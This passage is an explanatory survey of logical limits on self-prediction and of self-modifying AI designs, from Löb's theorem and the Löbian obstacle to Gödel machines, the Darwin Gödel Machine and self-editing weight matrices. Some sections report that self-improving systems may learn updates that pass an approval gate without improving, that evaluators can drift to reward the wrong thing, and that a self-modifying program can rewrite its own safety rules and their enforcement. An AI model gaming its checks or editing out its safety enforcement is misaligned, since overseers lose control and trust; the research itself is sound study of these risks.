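A system can also reproduce its own code with a very simple mechanism. Hintze selected one family of models for copying accurately with little computation, and the computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The family also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates different pieces of a text to each other. It did not need this layer because a table of which character belongs at which position was enough to reproduce the text. Such a table contains the whole program, but it cannot be used to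 predict what would happen if someone changed a line.

Hintze also tested whether models could use information in the text they copied. He added 100 facts to a program, in lines such as "Capital of France? Paris". A model trained only to reproduce the program copied all of these lines correctly but answered none of the questions when he asked them separately. He had to train a model on the individual questions as well before it could answer all 100.

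## What limits does logic set on reasoning about oneself?

Kleene's theorem lets any program obtain its own code. A program can therefore run a prediction procedure on itself and then act to make the prediction false.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Suppose a robot contains a predictor that forecasts whether the robot will press a button. The robot reads the forecast and does the opposite. The forecast is therefore always wrong, no matter how the predictor works. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

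Although inside information usually makes prediction easier, an outside observer could predict the robot perfectly by reading the forecast and reversing it. The predictor fails only because its output affects what the robot does.

The physicist David Wolpert proved that any finite prediction device can face a physical situation that contradicts its prediction. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes how to construct such a situation in a quantum device. The method takes a predictor that must answer by a deadline and produces a protocol whose controller runs that predictor on the protocol's own description. The contradiction comes entirely from self-reference, not from quantum randomness.

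The same argument limits how quickly a method can predict programs. Consider all the programs that finish within a million steps. Running any of them for a million steps shows what it does. Now suppose a predictor takes only half a million steps. A program could run this predictor on its own code, do the opposite of what it predicts, and still finish in time. So no method that fast can be right about every program in the group, though it could be right about most of them.

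### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to predict whether the second program itself would stop, and then do the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever gets a sum wrong. A program could apply the checker to itself, then add correctly if the checker reported errors and incorrectly if it reported none, so the checker's result would be wrong either way. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

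Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program adds correctly, and engineers often write programs in a restricted form that makes such proofs easier.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a system that checks proposed updates to itself. A program called a gate accepts or rejects each candidate replacement for the current program. In the paper's simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

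Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also prove a version in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and can read the code that generates the list. This is still impossible in general, because that code can include a candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's choice.

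Letting the gate flip coins does not help either, if it must still have at least a two-thirds chance of being right about every candidate. A program could go through all the possible coin flips and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts a given candidate. A gate that accepted whenever this probability was above one half would always be right without flipping coins, which is impossible.

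The guarantees return if the gate considers a limited number of candidates and judges each one only on, say, its first million steps. The troublesome candidate is then harmless, because it would have to run the whole gate, including the gate's million-step test of the candidate itself, and would run out of time. But the gate now guarantees improvement only on the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score on the limited test and lower the true score.

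### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A system could also try to prove facts about itself from axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can code statements and proofs as numbers, so PA can express facts about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for "PA proves P".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then it cannot prove its own consistency. The same holds for any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list.

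Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If PA proves □P → P, which means "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because □P → P looks like a harmless expression of confidence in PA.

The proof has four steps.

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". L can refer to itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself.
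2. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA also proves □L, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can reproduce. L and □L together imply P, so PA proves P. PA can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. We assumed that PA proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2, PA proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and from □L and step 3 it proves P.

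Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1. If PA proved this claim, by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

### Why an agent cannot approve a successor like itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem creates a problem for agents that rewrite themselves, now known as the Löbian obstacle. Their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

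Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule.

1. The successor will take an action b only if it finds a proof in PA that b is safe.
2. Before handing over, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. The agent doesn't know what the successor will do. So for every action b that the successor could take, it needs to prove "if PA proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
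4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this about b only if it also proves that b is safe.

Some of the actions are presumably dangerous, so PA should not prove that they are all safe. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor, even though the successor follows the same rule as the agent. The agent acts on its own proofs, but it cannot use their reliability as a step in a proof.

The agent could instead work out in advance every action its successor will take and prove that each is safe. This would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can find better actions than the agent can.

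The agent could also use a stronger system than its successor does. If it adds to PA the axiom that whatever PA proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses PA alone, but that successor cannot approve another that uses PA. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can approve a chain of ten successors, each with one layer fewer than the one before, after which the chain must stop.

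Löb's theorem can also help programs to reason about themselves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a game-playing program that can read its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to decide first. If there is a short proof that they both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, so the existence of the proof implies that they cooperate. Given this implication, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that such a proof exists, provided the programs search far enough. The programs can predict their own behaviour because proving that they will cooperate causes them to cooperate, whereas the button-pressing robot makes every prediction false.

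### Why randomising creates a fixed point

A correct forecast for the robot would be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still true after the robot reacts to it. With only two possible forecasts, "press" and "won't press", no fixed point exists, because the robot does the opposite of what each one predicts.

Now let the forecast be a probability q, and let the robot press the button with probability 1 − q. A forecast of 0.9 makes it press with probability 0.1, and a forecast of 0.2 makes it press with probability 0.8. But a forecast of 0.5 makes it press with probability 0.5, so this forecast is correct.

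The fixed point need not be one half. If the robot pressed with probability 0.9 − 0.5q, the correct forecast would be 0.6. A fixed point always exists when the true probability changes without jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph of the true probability against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of forecasts that affect one another.

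Expressing a forecast as a probability does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Suppose the robot reads the forecast probability that it will press the button, and presses only if that number is below 0.5. Any forecast below 0.5 makes it certain to press, and any other forecast makes it certain not to, so no forecast is correct. One solution is to hide the exact number from the robot and give it a random answer instead, "press" half the time and "won't press" half the time. If the robot does the opposite of the answer, it presses half the time, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

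Randomising removes the contradiction, but this forecast of one half, though correct, doesn't help predict what the robot will do on a particular occasion. Coin flips therefore could not make the gate work, because it had to be right about each candidate at least two-thirds of the time.

### Replacing truth with probability

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether it is true or false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in this theorem. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

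One approach gives each sentence a probability instead of calling it true or false, and lets sentences refer to those probabilities. Whenever a sentence's probability is strictly between a and b, the system must be certain that the probability lies in that range.

Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.8". If the system gave G a probability of 0.7, it would be certain that the probability was between 0.6 and 0.8. It would therefore be certain of G, which would make the probability 1. If the system gave G a probability of 0.9, it would be certain that the probability was above 0.8. It would therefore be certain that G was false, which would make the probability 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.8. The system is then certain that the probability is between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but unsure whether it is below 0.8.

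A system of this kind can reason about its own probabilities accurately to any number of decimal places, but not always exactly. This tiny uncertainty is enough to avoid the paradox. However, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, and does not give a way to calculate them.

### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer cannot. One that could tell whether any ordinary program halts would not solve the problem of self-prediction, because a program that uses the oracle is no longer ordinary, and the oracle cannot answer questions about it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

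A program queries an oracle on whether the probability that some program M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle must return yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, M would output 1 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. If it always answered no, M would always output 1, so the oracle should have answered yes. But if it answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer at random. If the threshold were 0.8 instead, the oracle could answer yes 20% of the time.

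Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such questions at once. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies even when an answer jumps from no to yes, as long as every mixture of the two is allowed at the jump.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action A would earn it 0.4 and action B 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5. The probability is greater than 0.5 exactly when B is better, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes B. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be 0.5 and the oracle could answer at random.

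This lets two such agents predict each other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other's choice with certainty, the loser would always switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. With a reflective oracle, each player chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that these agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

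However, no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* discusses versions that a program can approach in the limit. Such a program keeps revising its answers, and each answer eventually stops changing, but a user can never be sure that the current answer is final.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer can run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities at each step as new proofs arrive. Some of the statements are about the algorithm's own probabilities.

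Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices were wrong in some regular way, a trader could exploit the pattern, so the algorithm has to learn it.

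This applies to patterns in the algorithm's own beliefs. Consider, for each day n, the statement "on day n, the probability of this statement is less than 80%". If the price were well below 80 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy shares. If it were well above, the statement would be false and traders would sell. The algorithm therefore learns to set prices ever closer to 80 cents. Each statement is either true or false, but the price ends up so close to the threshold that no fast trader can compute which side it is on.

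The algorithm sets prices at which traders no longer want to trade, except in shares priced at almost exactly $1 or $0. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the rules require traders to react gradually to price changes. A trader can buy fewer and fewer shares as the price approaches 80 cents, but cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling. The algorithm finds approximate values for these prices by brute-force search.

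The algorithm also learns to trust its later estimates. When it estimates how likely a statement is, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above 95%, its estimate will eventually be at least about 95%. PA cannot trust its own proofs in a comparable way. The exception is paradoxical statements, for which the algorithm's later estimates could be predictably wrong.

The algorithm's confidence in PA is also partial. It becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to a million symbols long, or up to any other length that a program can calculate. But its probability that PA has no such proof at any length never reaches 1. Similarly, if a program never halts and PA can't prove this, the algorithm learns not to expect the program to halt within any particular length of time, but never becomes certain that it runs forever.

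Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses far too much computation, and their theorems guarantee that its predictions eventually become good but give no useful limit on how long this will take. It also has no procedure for making decisions, so it cannot use its trust in its future beliefs to decide whether to build a successor.

### Trusting a successor without a proof

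In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that do make decisions. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and ask when an agent that maximises its expected reward would have no incentive to modify itself.

One of their agents chooses a complete plan in advance, covering everything it might observe. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides, modifying itself never gives it a better result than choosing the best plan. Demski and colleagues find the proof of this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself.

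An agent that makes each decision separately has to trust its other decisions, and this can go wrong. Suppose an experimenter twice asks an agent to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory in between. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it should press red now, and it ends up with $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to modify itself.

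Demski and colleagues can prove that this kind of agent has no incentive to modify itself if they assume that it never falls into such traps. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions. So reasoning with probabilities removes Löb's theorem as an obstacle, but researchers still need to explain why an agent should trust itself.

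### What the limits mean for learned systems

These theorems rule out complete and certain self-knowledge in particular settings, but they don't explain the mistakes that language models make about themselves in current experiments. For example, GPT-5.5 wrongly predicted that a misleading statement would not change its answer to an arithmetic problem. It made this prediction in a separate query, so the prediction could not affect the answer and the diagonal argument did not apply. The halting problem did not apply either, because a model with a limit on its output length always stops. Anyone could have found the correct prediction by running the model a few times.

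The theorems also don't prevent a self-model from being mostly right. Even if one question in a thousand worked like the robot's button and made every prediction false, a model could still predict 99.9% of its answers. Feedback can matter more when developers retrain a model on a record of its own behaviour, since this may change that behaviour. A prediction would then have to account for its own effects, but if the feedback is gradual enough, there may be a fixed point, meaning a prediction that remains true after it has had those effects.

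A more ordinary limit is size. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world must use models that fit inside that world. Even a program that has its own complete code cannot simulate its entire run, so a useful self-model has to leave things out.

Critics of research on the Löbian obstacle argue that the obstacle matters little in practice. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without proving that their reasoning is sound, and software engineers prove useful facts about programs despite Rice's theorem. A system could also make only changes that it can easily check.

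Defenders of the research reply that self-modification requires much more reliability than ordinary self-prediction. Suppose a system makes a million changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%. They argue that formal proof is the only known way to get the error rate low enough, and that checking the details of each change would not be sufficient, because the first version can't check the design of the millionth, which may rely on ideas it doesn't understand. The first version therefore needs a general argument that every version will approve only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks this kind of argument.

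Moser and colleagues provide another reason to take the limits seriously. A system that can anticipate which proposals a gate will accept may learn to produce updates that pass without being improvements. A randomly chosen update is very unlikely to be bad if accepted and good if rejected, but searching for updates that pass makes such cases much more common.

This is a good reason for caution about systems that repeatedly approve their own changes, but it does not show that self-improvement requires proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the theorems limit self-improvement without making it impossible, and proposes that a system trust its successor only approximately and over a limited period. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but small errors can still build up from one version to the next, as they do in the series of updates Moser and colleagues constructed.

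## Does a system need to understand itself to rewrite itself?

Logic limits how certain a system can be that a change to itself is an improvement, but the system still has to choose which changes to make. Suppose a program sorts lists too slowly. It could change one of its lines at random, time itself on some test lists, and keep the change if it ran faster. Or it could measure how long each line takes, find that one loop uses 90% of the time, and rewrite that loop. Random changes require only a clock and a way to undo mistakes, whereas measuring each line gives the program information about itself that it uses to choose the edit.

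### Blind and directed edits

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, calls a modification blind if the system makes it without representing what it is changing, and reflexive if such a representation helps cause the modification. A system can also have a representation that has no effect on its modifications, as when a person studies a scan of their own brain but cannot change anything the scan shows.

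Koch separates how well a system understands itself from how deep a modification goes. A system might change a single weight, the procedure by which it learns, or the criterion by which it judges changes. A blind process can change the learning procedure, while a system with a detailed self-description might use it to change only one weight.

Koch's example of a blind process is gradient descent. It counts as self-modification only if we treat the network and its training program as one system, since otherwise the program is changing the network from outside. Calling it blind is debatable, because gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the loss, which is information about the network. But it measures only how a tiny change would affect the loss on the current examples, and has no representation of what any weight is for.

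### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) takes directed editing to its limit. It presents a design for a program that may rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Its software starts with a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources that actions use and the rewards they bring, what the designer knows about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's goal, and the machine's own initial code. The code can include this description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

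The goal is usually to maximise u, the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. Time spent searching for proofs can reduce this total, so the machine has to take its own computation time into account.

The proof searcher writes a candidate rewriting program, called switchprog, and tries to prove a target theorem:

u(state at time t, with the switch on) > u(state at time t, with the switch off)

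If the proof searcher completes the proof before time t, the machine turns the switch on and runs switchprog at time t. Switchprog may replace all the software, including the proof searcher. While the switch is off, the machine carries on as before and keeps looking for other rewrites.

The machine does not have to calculate either side of the inequality. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine will save more time than the edit takes, without knowing how much reward it will earn in its lifetime.

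The machine can also update its knowledge of itself. One instruction reads part of its memory and adds the contents to the current proof as a fact. Some parts of memory change too quickly for this. For example, reading the counter that tracks which instruction is running changes the counter, so the machine first checks whether reading a piece of memory would change it.

### In what sense its rewrites are optimal

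Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", by which he means that running switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof depends on what the machine would do with the switch off, which is to keep searching. The utility of leaving the switch off therefore includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. If waiting until tomorrow would lead to a much better rewrite, the machine could not prove that today's rewrite had higher utility than waiting.

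The comparison is between two entire futures, so it also covers all later self-modifications. A rewrite that damaged the machine's ability to improve would have to be worth that loss, and sometimes it would be. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding thing to do is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher, the part that used its self-knowledge to justify the deletion.

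The guarantee is that a rewrite is "optimal" only compared with what this particular searcher would go on to find, with both evaluated using the axioms. If the axioms describe the world incorrectly, the machine could correctly derive a rewrite that makes it worse. The machine also ignores every improvement it cannot prove, however large.

### Why proof has not been practical

One obstacle is the time needed to find proofs. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many short proof-writing programs, and each program's share of the time shrinks rapidly with its length. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the searcher could take about 10²⁰ seconds, or roughly 3 trillion years, to find it.

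Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, including this one. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful.

The other obstacle is writing the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving a change will help is impossible in practice for realistic AI systems. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. A proof would need axioms from which one could derive how a language model with billions of weights would respond to the tool.

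A machine may also face the Löbian obstacle when handing over to an equally strong proof searcher, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for recognising improvements. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only finitely many events. This is a fair reply, but it does not make the proofs easier to find.

### Testing edits instead of proving them

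Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built learners that did not use proofs. Their success-story algorithm lets a learner modify itself, including how it makes modifications, and occasionally checks whether reward has come in faster since each change. Suppose a learner has earned three points an hour since its first change, but only two and a half since its second. The algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first. It needs a record of changes and rewards, but no explanation of why a change helped.

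The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues applies a similar principle to agents built on language models. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code that tells the model what to do and gives it tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.
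2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits a copy of its code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive keeps agents even when they score worse than their parents, because their features may be useful several generations later. A version of the system without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, did worse.

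After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents acquired better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and procedures for reviewing their own work. The models did not change during these runs, so the gains came from the code around them.

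The benchmarks and the procedure for choosing parents also stayed fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say agents could in principle rewrite their own training code and train new models, but left this for future work because of the cost.

### How much self-knowledge the Darwin Gödel Machine uses

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent proposes an edit after reading about its own failures, so the edits are directed rather than random. Testing then filters out edits that break the agent. The system therefore tolerates bad self-knowledge, since an agent can misunderstand why it failed and still contribute if one of its offspring happens to do well.

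The information also comes from files and logs that anyone could read, so another agent that codes equally well might propose equally good edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared their system with one in which the original agent made all the edits, and theirs did better. But the original agent was a worse coder than its descendants, so the comparison supports the claim that better coders make better edits. It doesn't show whether an agent has any advantage in editing *itself*.

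An experimenter could test whether agents use the details of their own logs when they edit themselves by giving some of them the logs of a different agent with the same overall score. If their edits were just as helpful, the agents were relying on general knowledge of how coding agents fail, whereas worse edits would mean that the details of their own logs mattered. Even then, an outsider given an agent's own logs might edit it as well as the agent does.

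### Newer code-rewriting agents

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks and its offspring average 38%, while another solves 35% and its offspring average 45%. Judging by the clade favours the second agent, although its own score is lower. The measure uses the descendants' performance to estimate which agents are good starting points for improvement, and the agents themselves don't need to know this.

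Other systems let agents change more of the process. Gödel Agent rewrites its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds and improves its tools while working on a software problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, with making the modification procedure itself editable.

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that letting an agent edit another part of itself can raise but not lower the best performance it could reach, because it could always leave that part unchanged. The agent may still fall short of that performance, since its edits can also make the part worse. Some things, such as the computer's basic operations, stay fixed in any case.

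The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) also changes the evaluator. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold for self-improvement, describe it as evolving agents and evaluators together in separate stages. This could help once agents have nothing left to learn from the original tests. It is also risky because, as Schaul points out, nothing in the loop corrects the feedback used to correct an agent's behaviour. If the evaluator starts to reward the wrong thing, the agents will get better at it.

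### Networks that rewrite their own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code around a language model but not the model's weights. A network can also edit its own weights while it runs. In 1992 and 1993 Schmidhuber proposed a network with special units for reading and changing any of its weights. The network would select a weight from an N by N table by giving the weight's number, from 0 to N² − 1, in binary.

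Few practical studies followed. *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2018) describes a later design in which a neuron called Self outputs the network's whole table of connection weights. Other neurons can read this table and send back changes, which take effect at the next step.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, found a more efficient way to do this. Their network layer has a single table of weights, W. At each step it takes an input x and computes:

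```
y, k, q, β = W φ(x)
v_old = W φ(k)
v_new = W φ(q)
W_next = W + σ(β) (v_new − v_old) ⊗ φ(k)
```

The first line multiplies the input by the weights to produce the layer's ordinary output, y, and three things that control the edit. The key k selects the part of the table to change, the query q selects the part to copy from, and β is a learning rate. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ turns β into a number between 0 and 1.

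The next two lines read from the table. If φ(k) is almost entirely concentrated on the first position, v_old is roughly the first column of W. If φ(q) is concentrated on the second position, v_new is roughly the second column. The last line writes the change to the table. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table the same shape as W. In this example, if σ(β) is 0.5, the first column moves halfway towards the second. Usually φ(k) and φ(q) are spread over many positions, so each step changes many columns.

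The table that produces k, q and β is also the one being edited, so the network can change how it makes later edits. Gradient descent trains only the starting values of W. After that, the layer edits itself without any outside calculation of what would lower the loss.

Irie and colleagues first tested whether these edits helped the network learn new categories from a few examples. The network saw labelled images from five classes and then had to classify another image, so guessing would score 20%. With one example per class, it scored 97.4% on handwritten characters and 47.0% on small photographs. DeltaNet, in which one network with fixed weights edits the weights of another, scored 97.2% and 47.0%. With five photographs per class, DeltaNet did slightly better, scoring 62.7% to the network's 61.4%.

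The self-editing network did better than DeltaNet when the task changed partway through. After the images switched from handwritten characters to photographs, it classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet.

Irie and colleagues also trained agents on six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The self-editing network had an average normalised score of 20.0, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for an otherwise similar network that could not edit itself. In one game, Bigfish, self-editing nearly doubled the score of an agent trained on all six games, from 4.7 to 9.0, but made little difference to agents trained on Bigfish alone. This suggests that the edits helped the network adapt to whichever game it was playing.

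These results are good evidence that self-modification can be useful, but much weaker evidence that a network benefits from editing *itself* rather than another network. The gap between 20.0 and 18.6 is smaller than the variation between test runs.

They also provide little evidence of self-understanding. The network reads its own weights before changing them, so its edits depend on information about itself. But v_old records only what is stored in part of the table, not what that part does or what would happen if it changed. Training selected starting weights whose edits tend to help, and the network need not be able to predict that they will. Irie and colleagues found learning rates between 0.50 and 0.65 in the game-playing network but could not interpret them further.

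More recent work has applied selection to weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite GENOME (2026), which uses evolutionary methods to alter the low-rank adapters of language models. Like the self-copying networks of Pedersen and colleagues, GENOME relies on testing to identify good changes.

### The argument for an introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that improvement of this kind will eventually stall. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this ability introspection, a word that is used differently in research on self-reports.

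Their main formal support is a theorem about systems with "complete directed self-modification". Such a system can write any content into any part of its code, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do the same again afterwards. The theorem makes two assumptions about the system:

- **Self-containment:** nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code.
- **Directedness:** the system computes each edit itself, from its code and its inputs. This is a weaker requirement than choosing edits on the basis of self-knowledge.

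According to the theorem, any finite system of this kind contains a description of its whole working body and machinery that can turn that description back into code. The proof has three steps.

1. Consider an edit that changes nothing. To carry it out, the system must output its entire code as the next version of itself, so it must be able to produce its entire code.
2. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts. The system must therefore generate its code from a separate description, as a quine does.
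3. Nothing outside supplies the description or the machinery that expands it, so the system must contain both.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang discuss two cases that fall outside the theorem. A system does not need an internal description if the environment gives it its own code, as when an operator feeds a model its weights. If a system's changes are blind, like random mutations, it does not compute them and so does not need to know what it is changing. In their view, both kinds of system remain below the threshold because they depend on either outside help or luck.

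An external reward can indicate which version of a system is better, but the system still needs access to its own code to write that version.

They also prove that a self-modifying program of the kind they describe can reach any possible code through some series of edits. So no safety rule written into the program is guaranteed to survive, since the program can rewrite both the rule and whatever enforces it. They conclude that the enforcement must be somewhere the program cannot edit.

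### Does the argument hold?

The first step of the proof assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a complete new version. A system that edits itself in place can leave itself unchanged by doing nothing, and it can overwrite line 40 of its code without being able to read line 41. The self-referential weight matrix changes its weights in this way, without ever listing them. In Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's model, each program outputs its successor, so the theorem may hold there, but it does not cover every way a system can rewrite itself.

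The theorem also concerns complete self-modification, and a system can improve a great deal by modifying only part of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores, although it cannot change its language model or the process that selects its agents. Its agents also read their code from files that the surrounding software provides, so the system is not self-contained and the theorem does not apply to it.

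Blind change can also work, as long as something selects among the results. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang identify blind change with machines below von Neumann's critical size, but machines in von Neumann's scheme also acquire new abilities through random changes. Hintze's self-replicating language models are a small example of blind change working. They did not choose their copying errors, but selection still made the copying far more reliable. The models could produce a complete description of themselves but did not use it to decide what to change.

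The largest gap in the argument is between having a description and understanding it. A program that can print its code and edit it in any way may still be unable to identify which edits would be improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no procedure can always identify them, and accept that the right architecture does not guarantee better performance. They suggest that a system also needs an accurate model of how it works and where it goes wrong, but the theorem does not establish this.

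Their empirical evidence is that language models revising their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse without external feedback. A poor self-model could explain this, but so could the lack of feedback. Schaul calls a process without feedback mere self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine had external feedback and kept improving for many rounds, though nobody has shown that its agents had better self-models. An experiment could separate the two explanations by improving only a model's feedback in one condition and only its self-knowledge in another.

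### When a self-model is worth having

A system can therefore rewrite itself, and even improve, with little or no self-understanding, as long as it can test the results. A self-model can reduce the number of tests, even if it is incomplete and not very accurate. Suppose a fault lies in one line of a 1,000-line program, and each test takes an hour. A system that picks lines at random will need about 1,000 hours on average to pick the right one. If its self-model narrows the fault down to ten lines, it will need about ten hours.

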